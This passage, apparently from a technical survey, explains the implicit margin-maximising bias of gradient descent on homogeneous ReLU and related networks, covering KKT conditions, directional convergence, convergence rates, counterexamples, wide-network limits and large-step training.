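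For very small networks, one can find the limit by listing all the KKT points. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, did this for the network f(x) = φ(w₁x + b₁) − φ(w₂x + b₂) and two training examples, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. Up to rescaling, the only KKT point is (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). It gives f(x) = x between the two examples and puts the decision boundary at zero, as far as possible from both. Gradient flow must therefore converge to it from any point where the loss is below the threshold.

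### Why every limit direction meets the conditions

A limit direction is one to which θ/ρ comes arbitrarily close at arbitrarily late times. Lyu and Li's second theorem shows that every limit direction, rescaled to margin 1, is a KKT point. The proof starts from the bound on the growth of the smoothed margin and replaces the clock t by s = ln ρ. Let α be the angle between θ and its velocity, so that tan α = u/v. The bound becomes

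d ln(smoothed margin)/ds ≥ L tan² α.

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest normalised margin, so the integral of L tan² α over s is finite. But s goes to infinity because the weights grow without bound, so α must be close to zero at arbitrarily late times.

At such a time, θ is almost parallel to Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) ∇qᵢ, so the third KKT condition nearly holds with multipliers proportional to e^(−qᵢ). These are positive, as the second condition requires. Rescaling θ so that the smallest score is 1 satisfies the first condition. The fourth holds for the same reason as in a linear classifier. As the weights grow, the multiplier of any example whose score stays a fixed percentage above the smallest becomes negligible relative to those of the support vectors.

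Whenever θ/ρ comes close to a limit direction late in training, α is small at some nearby time, and the direction changes very little between the two times. The points at these nearby times satisfy the KKT conditions with errors that shrink to zero, so the limit direction satisfies them exactly.

The argument also gives a weak finite-time guarantee. ln ρ may have to grow by an amount of order 1/ε² before training reaches a point that meets the third condition with error ε. Since ρ grows only like a power of ln t, the resulting bound on the training time is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

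Lyu and Li derive a corollary that relates the network to a linear classifier. If each input's features are the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, evaluated at the limit direction, then the limit direction is the hard-margin SVM solution for those features. The limit cannot be computed in advance this way, because the features depend on it.

### How fast the loss falls and the weights grow

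The same analysis gives tight rates for the exponential and logistic losses:

S is of order 1/(t (ln t)^(2 − 2/L)) and ρ is of order (ln t)^(1/L).

A short calculation explains them. Late in training the motion is mostly radial, so the loss falls at a rate of about v², and v is about L S ln(1/S)/ρ. The smoothed margin is nearly constant, which makes ρ proportional to ln(1/S)^(1/L). Substituting gives

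−dS/dt ≈ constant × S² (ln(1/S))^(2 − 2/L),

and its solution is the stated rate. For L = 1 the loss falls like 1/t and the weights grow like ln t, exactly as in a linear classifier. For L = 2 the loss falls like 1/(t ln t) and the weights grow like √(ln t).

Nguyen and colleagues saw both rates in their 16-neuron networks on handwritten digits. The loss fell like 1/(t ln t) when they trained both layers and like 1/t when they fixed the output layer. For their three-point example, they also computed the constant and found that the summed loss tends to 5/(ηt), where η is the step size.

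A faster fall in the loss does not make the margin converge faster. Whatever the order L, ρ^L grows like ln t, so the bound on the gap between the smoothed and normalised margins still shrinks only like ln n / ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved a matching limit on speed for the decision boundary itself in their two-neuron network. With small constant steps, the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

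The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows like ln t. Except for a negligible set of starting points where that constant is zero, the boundary approaches the midpoint at rate 1/ln t and no faster. For example, if the constant is 0.5, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the midpoint takes roughly 5 × 10²¹/η steps. In simulations with standard initialisations, convergence was often even slower. This result covers only two examples and two neurons. Extending it to large networks is a plausible conjecture, since the slowness comes from the growth of the weights, not from anything peculiar to the data.

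### Does the direction settle?

Lyu and Li's theorem does not rule out a path that keeps turning forever while its margin slowly rises, and so has many limit directions. They constructed such a case from the "Mexican hat", a known infinitely differentiable surface with a valley that spirals towards a circle. They turned this surface into a homogeneous function of three parameters and used it as the network output. When the path starts in the valley, the direction of θ circles forever, and every point on the circle is a limit direction.

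Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that θ/ρ converges to a single direction when ordinary homogeneous networks are trained by gradient flow. They add one assumption, that the network's output is definable in an o-minimal structure that includes the exponential function. Definable functions can be built from polynomials and exponentials using a list of permitted operations, including composition and taking maxima, and they cannot oscillate infinitely often. Networks that combine ReLU, max-pooling, linear and convolutional layers in any way are definable, but the Mexican hat function is not, because it oscillates infinitely often. Under this assumption, the path of θ/ρ on the unit sphere has finite length, so it must converge to a single point.

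The proof bounds how far the direction of the weights moves for each unit of smoothed margin gained. If a walker is a height h below a summit and the slope is about √h, the remaining path length is the integral of 1/√h, or 2√h, which is finite. If the slope vanishes too quickly as h shrinks, the integral diverges and the walk may never end. A Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality rules out the second case by providing an increasing function Ψ, with Ψ(0) = 0, such that the slope does not become too small when the remaining height is measured by Ψ(h) instead of h. For the network, h is the gap a − m(t) between the smoothed margin m(t) and its limit a. Late in training, the path length after time t is then at most a constant times Ψ(a − m(t)), which is finite.

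Earlier versions of this inequality applied either to analytic functions, which excludes ReLU, or to functions that grow no faster than polynomials, which excludes the exponential loss, so Ji and Telgarsky had to prove new ones. Their proof has separate arguments for times when the smoothed margin's gradient is mostly tangential and times when it has a large enough radial part.

Directional convergence implies that the normalised score of every training example converges, not only the smallest. It also implies that the predicted label eventually stops changing on any input where the limiting network's output is nonzero. This can happen long after the network has fitted the data. Ji and Telgarsky trained a network of 10,000 squared ReLU neurons with fixed output signs on points in the plane. Its prediction surface when it first classified every training point correctly looked clearly different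 from the surface after much longer training.

For networks whose gradients are locally Lipschitz, which includes those with squared ReLU activations but not ReLU, they also proved alignment, meaning that the angle α between θ and its velocity tends to zero. Lyu and Li's argument shows only that α is small at some late times. The angle might in principle grow again, because the smoothed margin tends to the true margin, which has kinks where the lowest-scoring example changes.

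These results concern the end of training. Weights can also converge in direction early in training, while they are still tiny. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, describe that early limit as a KKT point of a different problem, maximising the correlation between outputs and labels.

### What experiments show

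The theorems for ReLU networks assume gradient flow. Lyu and Li extended theirs to gradient descent with small steps, but only for networks whose output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU. Later, *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) covered subgradient descent, following the margin directly instead of a smoothed version. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers Adam and Muon on smooth homogeneous networks.

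In their 2019 experiments, Lyu and Li trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, using random batches of 100 images. At a constant step size of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. Its normalised margin kept rising afterwards, but only to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. They then made the step size inversely proportional to the current loss, as in the faster schedules for linear classifiers. In the same number of epochs, the training loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the normalised margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³. Networks with bias terms in every layer, which are not homogeneous, behaved in the same way. These margins are divided by the product of the layers' norms, so their small values are informative only in comparisons between runs.

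The larger margin did not improve test accuracy. Under the loss-based schedule, the network without bias terms in its later layers had a normalised margin of 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ and a test accuracy of 99.3% after 38 epochs. After 10,000 epochs, the margin was about 21 times as large and the accuracy was 99.1%. However, the longer training made the network more robust to small disturbances of both training and test images.

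In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) trained both layers of a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons and no bias terms on 100 MNIST images, half of them threes and half sixes, using the logistic loss and a constant step size. This is the theorem's homogeneous L = 2 case, except that the steps are finite. Over eight random starts, gradient descent reached an average normalised margin of 0.507 (standard deviation 0.039). Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, reached only 0.026 from the same starts. Part of this difference may come from the stopping rules, because gradient descent ran for up to 20,000 steps while sign descent stopped once the loss fell below 10⁻⁷. But sign descent had fitted all 100 images by then, so low loss by itself does not bring a large Euclidean margin. Fan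 and Szepesvári could not compare 0.507 with the true maximum, because computing that maximum exactly is intractable for such a network.

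## Does the network reach the largest possible margin?

The network does not always reach the largest possible margin. Every maximum satisfies the KKT conditions, but other points can too, just as a function's derivative is zero at minima and saddle points as well as at maxima. The margin problem for a two-layer network is non-convex because the network multiplies the weights of its two layers together and its neurons switch on and off. Gradient flow can therefore converge to a KKT point with a much smaller normalised margin than the best one. Proofs that training reaches the maximum exist for very wide networks and for several special kinds of data.

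### A KKT point that is not even a local maximum

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a counterexample with two training inputs, x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. The network has two ReLU neurons without bias terms, and gradient flow trains both layers. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither. The second neuron's gradient is zero, so its weights never change, and the first neuron must fit both examples. The first neuron's weights grow without bound, and its weight vector turns towards (0, 1), the direction halfway between the two inputs.

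After rescaling to margin 1, the limit has w₁ = (0, 2) and a₁ = 2, and the second neuron's weights are all zero. It meets all four KKT conditions, with a multiplier of 2 for each example. Yet a network that uses one neuron per example has a much larger normalised margin. All three networks below output 1 on both inputs, and each neuron's input and output weights have equal norms.

| Network | a₁w₁ | a₂w₂ | Squared length of θ | Normalised margin |
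|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of training | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | 8 | 0.125 |
| Slight change to the limit | (0.1, 3.6) | (−0.19, 0.05) | 7.59 | 0.132 |
| Best network | (0.94, 0.24) | (−0.94, 0.24) | 3.88 | 0.258 |

The second row shows that the limit is not even a local maximum of the margin. For every 0.1 of output that the second neuron supplies on x₂, its squared length rises by about 0.19, while the first neuron can tilt towards x₁ and reduce its squared length by about 0.4. The KKT conditions do not detect this improvement because they involve only first-order changes in the weights, and when the second neuron's weights have size ε, both its output and its squared length are of order ε².

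Vardi and colleagues point out that such starting points occur with constant probability under standard random initialisation. For these two inputs, about 0.6% of Gaussian starts qualify. The loss of margin can be arbitrarily large. With inputs (±1, 0.01), the limit's normalised margin is about one fiftieth of the best possible, but only about one Gaussian start in 100,000 qualifies. A wider network is less likely to fail this way because it is more likely to start with a neuron that is active on only one of the inputs.

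Vardi and colleagues also constructed a ReLU network with four hidden neurons that converges to a KKT point that is not a local optimum, even though every neuron has nonzero weights. They prove that a KKT point is a local optimum if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. Small changes to the weights then switch no neuron on or off, and with the pattern of active neurons fixed, minimising the norm becomes a convex problem in the products aⱼwⱼ. The point may still not be globally optimal, because a different activation pattern may allow a larger margin.

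Fully connected linear networks, which have no ReLU, always reach the largest possible margin, whatever their depth. If some connections are missing, a two-layer linear network still reaches it as long as no hidden neuron's weights vanish in the limit. This guarantee does not hold for convolutional layers, in which several neurons share the same weights.

### Infinitely wide networks

The two-neuron network got stuck because it had no neuron pointing in a useful direction. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) instead studied a network with infinitely many neurons whose initial weights cover every direction.

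Each neuron has a weight vector that combines its input and output weights. The network is homogeneous of order 2 in these weights, so a neuron whose vector has length r contributes r² times as much as one of length 1 in the same direction. A two-layer network is therefore a distribution of mass over directions, where each neuron adds its squared length to the mass in its direction. The variation norm of a function is the smallest total mass with which such a network can represent it. Chizat and Bach call the space of functions with finite variation norm F₁. This space is non-Hilbertian because its norm, unlike Euclidean length, does not come from an inner product.

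Maximising the margin with a total mass of at most 1 is a convex problem, because the output is linear in the mass at each direction. Chizat and Bach prove that gradient flow on the infinitely wide network finds a global solution under these assumptions:

- The loss has an exponential tail.
- The output of each neuron is homogeneous of order 2 in its weights and has a Lipschitz gradient. This excludes ReLU but allows squared ReLU.
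- The network can fit any labels on the training inputs.
- The initial distribution of neurons puts some mass near every direction.
- The relative weights of the examples in the gradient converge, and so does the normalised distribution of mass.

The last assumption is a significant gap because the theorem describes the limit only if one exists. Chizat and Bach left proving convergence as an open problem.

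The reason for global optimality is a difference in growth rates. Let pᵢ be the share of example i in the gradient and h_θ(x) the output of a neuron with unit-length weights θ. After a change of clock that removes the shrinking of the gradient, the mass of a neuron pointing in direction θ grows at the relative rate 4G(θ), where

G(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ h_θ(xᵢ).

If the mass settled on directions where G is not largest, the neurons near a direction with larger G would grow exponentially faster and end up with almost all the mass. The limit can therefore have mass only where G is largest, which is the optimality condition of the convex problem.

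The two-input counterexample fits this account. With equal shares, a neuron pointing towards (0, 1) has G = 0.125, and one pointing towards x₁ has G = 0.258. A neuron close to x₁ would therefore grow about twice as fast and come to dominate, but the two-neuron network has no such neuron. The infinite network can fail in the same way if its initial neurons do not cover all directions. For example, neurons that all start at the same point stay together.

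For finite networks, Chizat and Bach deduce that the normalised margin tends to the largest possible value as the width and the training time both go to infinity, but they do not say how wide the network must be or how long training takes. Ji and Telgarsky later gave a version for finite networks, but the required width is exponential in the input dimension. For ReLU itself, Chizat and Bach have only a partial result, which assumes a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set and adds a strong regularity condition.

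*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the argument to losses that weight examples differently and arrives at the same margin problem. Multiplying an exponential loss by a constant c only shifts the score by ln c, which is negligible once the scores are large, so giving a suspect training label a small but fixed weight does not change the limit.

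### Training only the output layer

If the hidden weights keep their random initial values and gradient descent trains only the output weights, the network is a linear classifier on fixed features. The linear theory then applies, and the limit is a kernel support vector machine, which maximises the margin in a space with an inner product. Chizat and Bach call this space F₂. Its functions have the form

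f(x) = ∫ φ(w · x + b) g(w, b) dτ(w, b),

where τ is the uniform distribution of the random hidden weights and g(w, b) is the output weight given to each neuron. The norm is the root mean square of g.

The two norms differ most for functions that rely on specialised neurons. Suppose a function needs a total output weight A from neurons in a small region that contains a fraction s of the random neurons. Its variation norm is about A however small the region is. In F₂, those neurons need output weights of about A/s each, so the norm is about A/√s. For s = 0.01 the F₂ norm is ten times the variation norm, and it grows without limit as s tends to zero. In high dimension, only a tiny fraction of random neurons point close to any given direction, so a kernel machine needs a large F₂ norm to rely on a few well-chosen ones.

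Chizat and Bach compared training both layers of a ReLU network with training only the output layer, using 1,000 hidden neurons. The labels depended on which of nine small discs contained the first two coordinates of the input, and the other coordinates were random. Training both layers gave a lower test error. With two-dimensional inputs, the decision boundary was made of straight pieces when both layers were trained and smooth curves when only the output layer was. They also proved a bound on the test error of F₁ margin maximisers. When a low-dimensional projection separates the classes, the exponent in this bound does not depend on the input dimension.

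Training both layers can still resemble kernel training at first. When Chizat and Bach started a ReLU network from very large random weights, the weights initially changed little relative to their size. The classifier approached the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel, which describes the network's linear approximation around its initial weights. It moved on to the F₁ solution only much later. The margin a network has maximised can therefore depend on when training stops.

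### Symmetric data and small initial weights

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, proved global margin maximisation without requiring a wide network. Their proof covers a two-layer leaky ReLU network without bias terms, with both layers trained by gradient flow. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every training input x with label y, the set also contains −x with label −y.

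Under these assumptions, every maximum-margin network computes a linear function. Part of the reason is an averaging argument. For any network f, let g(x) = (f(x) − f(−x))/2. On symmetric data, g has at least the margin of f, because its score on each example is the average of f's scores on that example and its negation. Replacing each neuron of f with two copies, one with all its signs reversed, and dividing all weights by √2 gives g without changing the total squared length of the weights. For leaky ReLU with slope γ, each such pair of neurons computes a linear function, because φ(q) − φ(−q) = (1 + γ)q. A linear classifier therefore attains the largest margin, and Lyu and colleagues show that it is the one a linear SVM would choose.

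Even for symmetric data, there are other KKT points with nonlinear boundaries and smaller margins. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow avoids these points and reaches the global maximum margin with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), where m is the number of hidden neurons. This bound is 50% for two neurons and 99.8% for ten. The result also requires two mild technical conditions, that no input is exactly perpendicular to the average signed example μ and that gradient flow has a unique path from certain starting points.

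The proof follows training through three phases.

1. While the weights are tiny, all outputs are close to zero and all examples have the same weight in the gradient. Each neuron then evolves almost independently, with dw/dt proportional to aμ and da/dt proportional to w · μ. Writing μ̄ for the unit vector along μ, the combination a + w · μ̄ grows exponentially and a − w · μ̄ decays. By the time the neuron is no longer tiny, w points almost exactly along μ̄ or −μ̄, depending on the initial sign of a + w · μ̄. Smaller initial weights allow more time for this alignment.
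2. All neurons with positive output weights now point in nearly the same direction, and so do all neurons with negative output weights. The network behaves like one with only two neurons. This requires at least one neuron of each sign, and the chance that all m have the same sign is 2 × 2^(−m), which explains the probability in the theorem.
3. The two-neuron network turns from the direction of μ to the maximum-margin direction. Lyu and colleagues then show that gradient flow stays near a local maximum of the margin if it gets close enough with large enough weights, and converges to a direction with the same margin. The step is necessary because the approximation by two neurons holds only for a finite time.

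### Three added points that spoil the result

The symmetry assumption is essential. Lyu and colleagues show that adding three examples to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow converge to a linear decision boundary with a suboptimal margin. Let u be the unit vector along the original maximum-margin direction and v a unit vector perpendicular to it. The new examples all have label +1 and lie at Hu, εu + Kv and εu − Kv, where H and K are large and ε is small.

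The distant example Hu dominates the average signed example, so the neurons line up with u early in training. Neurons with a positive output weight are fully active on Hu, while those with a negative output weight respond to it only with the smaller slope γ. The positive neurons therefore grow much faster and determine the final classifier, which behaves like a single leaky ReLU neuron pointing along u. The other two added examples lie just inside the correct side of its boundary, far apart from each other. They are arranged like the two inputs in the counterexample of Vardi and colleagues, where one neuron halfway between the inputs produces tiny scores and two neurons, each pointing towards one input, would do much better.

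This happens with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m) if the initial weights are small enough. All three added labels agree with the original linear classifier, so the margin can be suboptimal even without label noise. A suboptimal margin may be desirable if the true rule is linear, since the network with the largest margin would have a nonlinear boundary.

### Orthogonally separable data

*The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data* (Phuong and Lampert, 2021) completely describes the limit for ReLU networks under a stronger assumption on the data. A dataset is orthogonally separable if any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have an inner product of at most zero. Every training input could then serve as the weight vector of a linear classifier that fits all the labels.

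They train both layers by gradient flow from very small weights, with each neuron's input and output weights equal in norm. They also assume that the support vectors of each class span the whole input space, a condition they expect could be dropped. For almost all such datasets, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−p) for p hidden neurons, the network converges in direction to

f(x) = c₊ φ(w₊ · x) − c₋ φ(w₋ · x), with c₊, c₋ ≥ 0.

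Early in training, every neuron becomes either inactive on all examples or active on exactly one class, and its activation pattern stays fixed afterwards. The network then consists of two separate linear networks, one for each class, and the known results for linear networks apply. Each active neuron therefore ends up pointing in the direction of w₊ or w₋, however wide the network is. The vector w₊ is the shortest one with w · x ≥ 1 for all positive examples, and w₋ is its counterpart for the negative examples. Lyu and colleagues add that every KKT point has the largest possible margin in this setting.

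Phuong and Lampert trained a network with 100 neurons on 500 examples in 20 dimensions, using stochastic gradient descent instead of gradient flow. The trained weight matrix effectively had rank two, and most neurons had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted direction. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that the hidden-layer outputs of such networks also develop neural collapse, a simple structure that researchers often observe in the last layer of trained networks. According to the paper, bias terms can destroy orthogonal separability because they add 1 to every inner product. The property usually survives if the inputs have length much greater than 1.

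Label noise violates the theorem's assumption more severely. If a class has at least two examples and one of them is mislabelled, that example has a positive inner product with an example of the opposite label. The theorem therefore does not apply to a network that has fitted noisy labels.

### Nearly orthogonal data

In high dimension, there is a condition that involves only the inputs and so allows any labels, including random ones. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, study leaky ReLU networks with fixed output weights ±1/√m, in which gradient flow trains only the hidden layer. They assume that

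R_min² ≥ 3γ⁻³ (R_max/R_min)² n maxᵢ≠ⱼ |xᵢ · xⱼ|,

where R_min and R_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest inputs. For independent Gaussian inputs, this holds once the dimension d exceeds n² by a sufficient factor. The constants are demanding: with 100 Gaussian examples and γ = 0.5, the condition needs a dimension of around 10⁸.

Under this assumption, gradient flow fits the data from any starting point, and the margin problem has only one KKT point, which is its global optimum. At that point:

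- Every training example has a score of exactly 1, so all of them are support vectors.
- All neurons with a positive output weight are identical, and so are all those with a negative one. The weight matrix has rank at most two.
- The decision boundary is linear, although the network's output is not a linear function.

The equal scores follow from the KKT conditions. If the inputs were exactly orthogonal, no other example would affect the score of example i, so it would be a positive constant times λᵢ‖xᵢ‖², where λᵢ is the example's multiplier. An example with λᵢ = 0 would then have a score of zero, which violates the margin constraint. All multipliers must therefore be positive, and a positive multiplier means the score is 1. Frei and colleagues show that the argument still holds when the inner products between inputs are small but nonzero.

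Maximising the margin in parameter space does not quite give the best linear boundary. The linear classifier with the same boundary as the network has a margin of at least (κ + γ)/2 times the best linear margin, where κ² is the number of neurons of the less common sign divided by the number of the more common sign. With equal numbers and γ = 0.5, this guarantees 75% of the best linear margin.

Gradient flow reaches rank two only in the limit, but gradient descent can reduce the stable rank early in training. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values of the weight matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. For a smoothed leaky ReLU and small initial weights, Frei and colleagues prove that a single step of gradient descent reduces the stable rank to at most a constant, and that it stays bounded throughout training. On CIFAR-10, whose inputs are not nearly orthogonal,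 the effect depended on the initial scale. With TensorFlow's default initialisation, the stable rank of a network with 512 neurons never fell below 74. With smaller initial weights it dropped to 3.25, and it rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit.

Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, analyse gradient descent with small finite steps instead of gradient flow, and use unsmoothed activations. On nearly orthogonal data, the normalised scores of all training examples become equal in the limit for both ReLU and leaky ReLU. The weight norm and the loss change at the same rates as in a linear classifier. For leaky ReLU, the weights of the positive neurons and those of the negative neurons each have a stable rank that tends to 1. For ReLU, they prove only that the stable rank stays below a constant, and in an example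 with exactly orthogonal inputs it tends to about 2. They prove that the network reaches a KKT point only for leaky ReLU, assuming that the direction of the weights converges.

A ReLU network can give all examples equal scores without reaching the largest margin. Suppose the inputs are orthogonal and equally long. A ReLU neuron that starts out inactive on an example receives no gradient from it, and the other examples cannot change the neuron's response to it. Each positive neuron therefore helps to fit only the positive examples on which it was active at the start, about half of them. To reach the same output, the weights that fit each example must be twice as large as if all positive neurons contributed. Doubling the weights on half as many neurons doubles the squared norm, so the normalised margin is about 1/√2, or 71%, of the maximum. This happens from typical random starts, even in wider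 networks, when the output weights are fixed. Leaky ReLU avoids the problem because inactive neurons still receive a gradient.

### One-dimensional inputs and skip connections

For one-dimensional inputs, *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which functions have the smallest norm. Each ReLU neuron aφ(wx + b) adds one kink to the output, where the slope changes by |aw|. If the norm leaves out the bias terms, the smallest half squared norm that can produce a slope change equals the size of that change. Minimising the norm then means finding a function that fits all labels with margin 1 and bends as little as possible in total.

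Their theorem assumes that the label changes at least three times along the line. If the norm excludes the biases, the optimal functions are exactly the piecewise linear ones that take the values ±1 at the two training points on either side of every label change and bend only within the groups of equally labelled points between two changes, downwards over positive groups and upwards over negative ones. There are usually infinitely many such functions. If the norm includes the biases, as in the theorem of Lyu and Li, a kink at position p adds √(1 + p²) times its slope change to the norm. The optimal function is then unique, with a single kink in each of these groups, provided that the first two groups of points lie to the left of zero and the last two to the right.

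Take the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. The best function has slopes −2, 1 and −2 and kinks at −1 and 1, so its norm penalty is 3 + 3 = 6. Drabik and colleagues found plateaus of KKT points with penalties of 7 and 11, whose functions have unnecessary kinks outside the data. These figures leave out the biases, but suboptimal KKT points also occur when the norm includes them.

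Adding a skip connection removes all these suboptimal points. A skip connection is an extra term a₀x + b₀ in the output, and its two parameters do not count towards the norm. The optimal functions stay the same, but every KKT point becomes a global optimum. The proof uses the identity φ(q) − φ(−q) = q, which means that reversing a neuron's direction changes the output only by a linear function, which the skip connection can cancel. Small changes can therefore improve any suboptimal network, even if its neurons face the wrong way. Without the skip connection, those changes would not be available in that case.

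Lyu and Li's theorem does not show that gradient flow on the logistic loss finds the maximum margin in a network with a skip connection, because the extra term breaks the homogeneity that the theorem requires. Drabik and colleagues prove that when such a network is trained with a weak explicit penalty on the norm, every stationary point that fits all the labels is a global minimum. In experiments with this penalty and the Adam optimiser, networks with a skip connection consistently came close to the global minimum. Without one, the best of 60 runs reached it, but the average run usually ended well above it.

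Drabik and colleagues leave open which KKT points gradient flow selects in networks without a skip connection when there is no explicit penalty. Their exact solutions make it possible to test this by comparing the margin after long training with the true maximum, but the test would be difficult because the direction converges slowly.

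## Does the margin grow under realistic training?

The margin usually grows under realistic training, but slowly, and which margin grows depends on the optimiser. The theorems so far describe gradient flow that runs forever on an exactly homogeneous network. Practitioners instead take a limited number of finite-sized steps on random batches of data, often with the Adam optimiser, and their networks usually have skip connections, bias terms or smooth activations. Theorists have relaxed these idealisations only one or two at a time.

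### Training for a finite time

Smorodinsky and colleagues study a two-neuron ReLU network with two training examples, at −1 and 1. Its decision boundary approaches the midpoint only at rate 1/ln t. The margin, which they measure as the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, therefore approaches its maximum of 1 just as slowly.

Under the standard He initialisation, the biases start at zero and the weights are random. The boundary starts at the midpoint, so the margin is already optimal. Training then reduces the margin, because the neuron with the smaller weight gives its example the lower score and so receives larger updates, and its bias grows larger than the other neuron's. The updates later become equal, but the difference between the biases remains, and the boundary moves back towards the midpoint only as the weights grow.

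When gradient descent takes small steps, an explicit formula gives the boundary's position. The table uses the initial weights w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = −0.75, which have about the median imbalance among successful random starts.

| Step size × number of steps | Distance of boundary from midpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.063 |
| 10⁴ | 0.036 |
| 10⁶ | 0.025 |

At a step size of 0.05, the last row corresponds to 20 million steps. The margin is then 97.5% of its maximum, and reaching 99% would take about 6 × 10⁹ times as many steps. In about a tenth of successful runs, the difference between the biases converges to 1 or more. With a difference of 1, reaching 99% takes on the order of 10⁴⁴ steps at the same step size. A training run of ordinary length therefore stops short of the maximum margin, but in this example only by a few per cent, which matters little unless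 an application needs the exact maximum.

Smorodinsky and colleagues also prove a bound for finite times. If w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3 and w₂ between −0.5 and 0, then at every step t ≥ 7/η the boundary is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) from the midpoint, where η is the step size. They conclude that slow recovery has a constant probability under He initialisation, though only about 0.15% of random starts fall in this range. They argue, but do not prove, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same pair of neurons can occur inside them.

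### Early alignment in linear classifiers

Gradient descent can move quickly toward the maximum-margin direction at first, even though its final convergence is slow. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, studied this for linear classifiers with the exponential loss. He measures misalignment as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction. In his simulations, the misalignment levels off long before the weights stop growing noticeably. In the two-example linear classifier discussed earlier, the cosine likewise rises from 0.60 to 0.97 by t = 10, when the loss is still 0.10.

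Bao's proof shows that the misalignment falls at a rate equal to the loss divided by the length of the weights, times a factor that measures how strongly the data pull the weights towards the maximum-margin direction. While this factor stays above a positive constant, the loss falls like 1/t and the length grows like ln t. The misalignment therefore falls at a rate of about 1/(t ln t), so its total reduction by time t is about ln ln t. The time needed for a given reduction is doubly exponential in that reduction, and Bao shows that this is tight.

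The pull fades as the weights approach their target, so the theorem guarantees only moderate alignment, typically a cosine of about √γ between the two, where γ is the largest achievable margin for inputs of length at most 1. For γ = 0.1 this means an angle of about 72°, compared with 84° from the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm. In the simulations, the weights align much more closely than the theorem guarantees.

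In early alignment, many neurons in a network with small initial weights turn towards a few key directions, whereas in Bao's result a single weight vector approaches the final answer. Lyu and colleagues used early alignment in their proof, and *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) gives a general account of it for ReLU networks.

### Large steps and the edge of stability

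Gradient descent with step size η on the loss ½λw² multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. If the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and w diverges. For a network, the sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. During ordinary full-batch training, the sharpness often hovers around 2/η while the loss falls unevenly. This regime, called the edge of stability, has no counterpart in gradient flow.

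Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, analyse two phases of training with the logistic loss. At first the loss oscillates. Once the average loss falls below

1/(η(2ρ² + β)),

it decreases at every later step. Here ρ bounds the length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, and β bounds how quickly that gradient changes. Doubling the step size halves the threshold.

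The margin guarantee needs a lower average loss, at most half the first threshold and at most 1/(2n e^(κ+2)), where n is the number of examples. The number κ bounds how far the network f is from being homogeneous of order 1, meaning that |f − w · ∇f| ≤ κ for every weight vector w. For the SiLU activation x/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth relative of ReLU, κ is 1, so 1,000 examples require an average loss of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Once the loss is this low, a modified margin increases at every step. The normalised margin is at least as large as the modified margin, and at most 1 + c/ln(1/L) times as large, where L is the loss and c a constant. The normalised margin can therefore dip, but the largest possible dip shrinks as the loss falls.

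This result covers two-layer networks with fixed output weights and smooth activations such as SiLU, GELU and Softplus, but not ReLU. Some networks can never reach the threshold. For example, the output of a sigmoid network in this setting is at most 1 in size, so its average loss cannot fall below 0.313. Cai and colleagues prove that training reaches the threshold if the data are linearly separable and the slope of the activation stays away from zero. When the step size η is large, the oscillation then ends within a number of steps proportional to η. With a step size proportional to the planned number of steps T, the final loss is of order 1/T², as in the linear case.

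They also trained a four-layer GELU network, which their theorem does not cover, on 6,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. With a step size of 0.2 the loss oscillated before settling, while with 0.005 it fell steadily. The normalised margin rose in both runs once the loss was falling steadily, and the larger step gave better test accuracy. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the margin from other effects of the step size.

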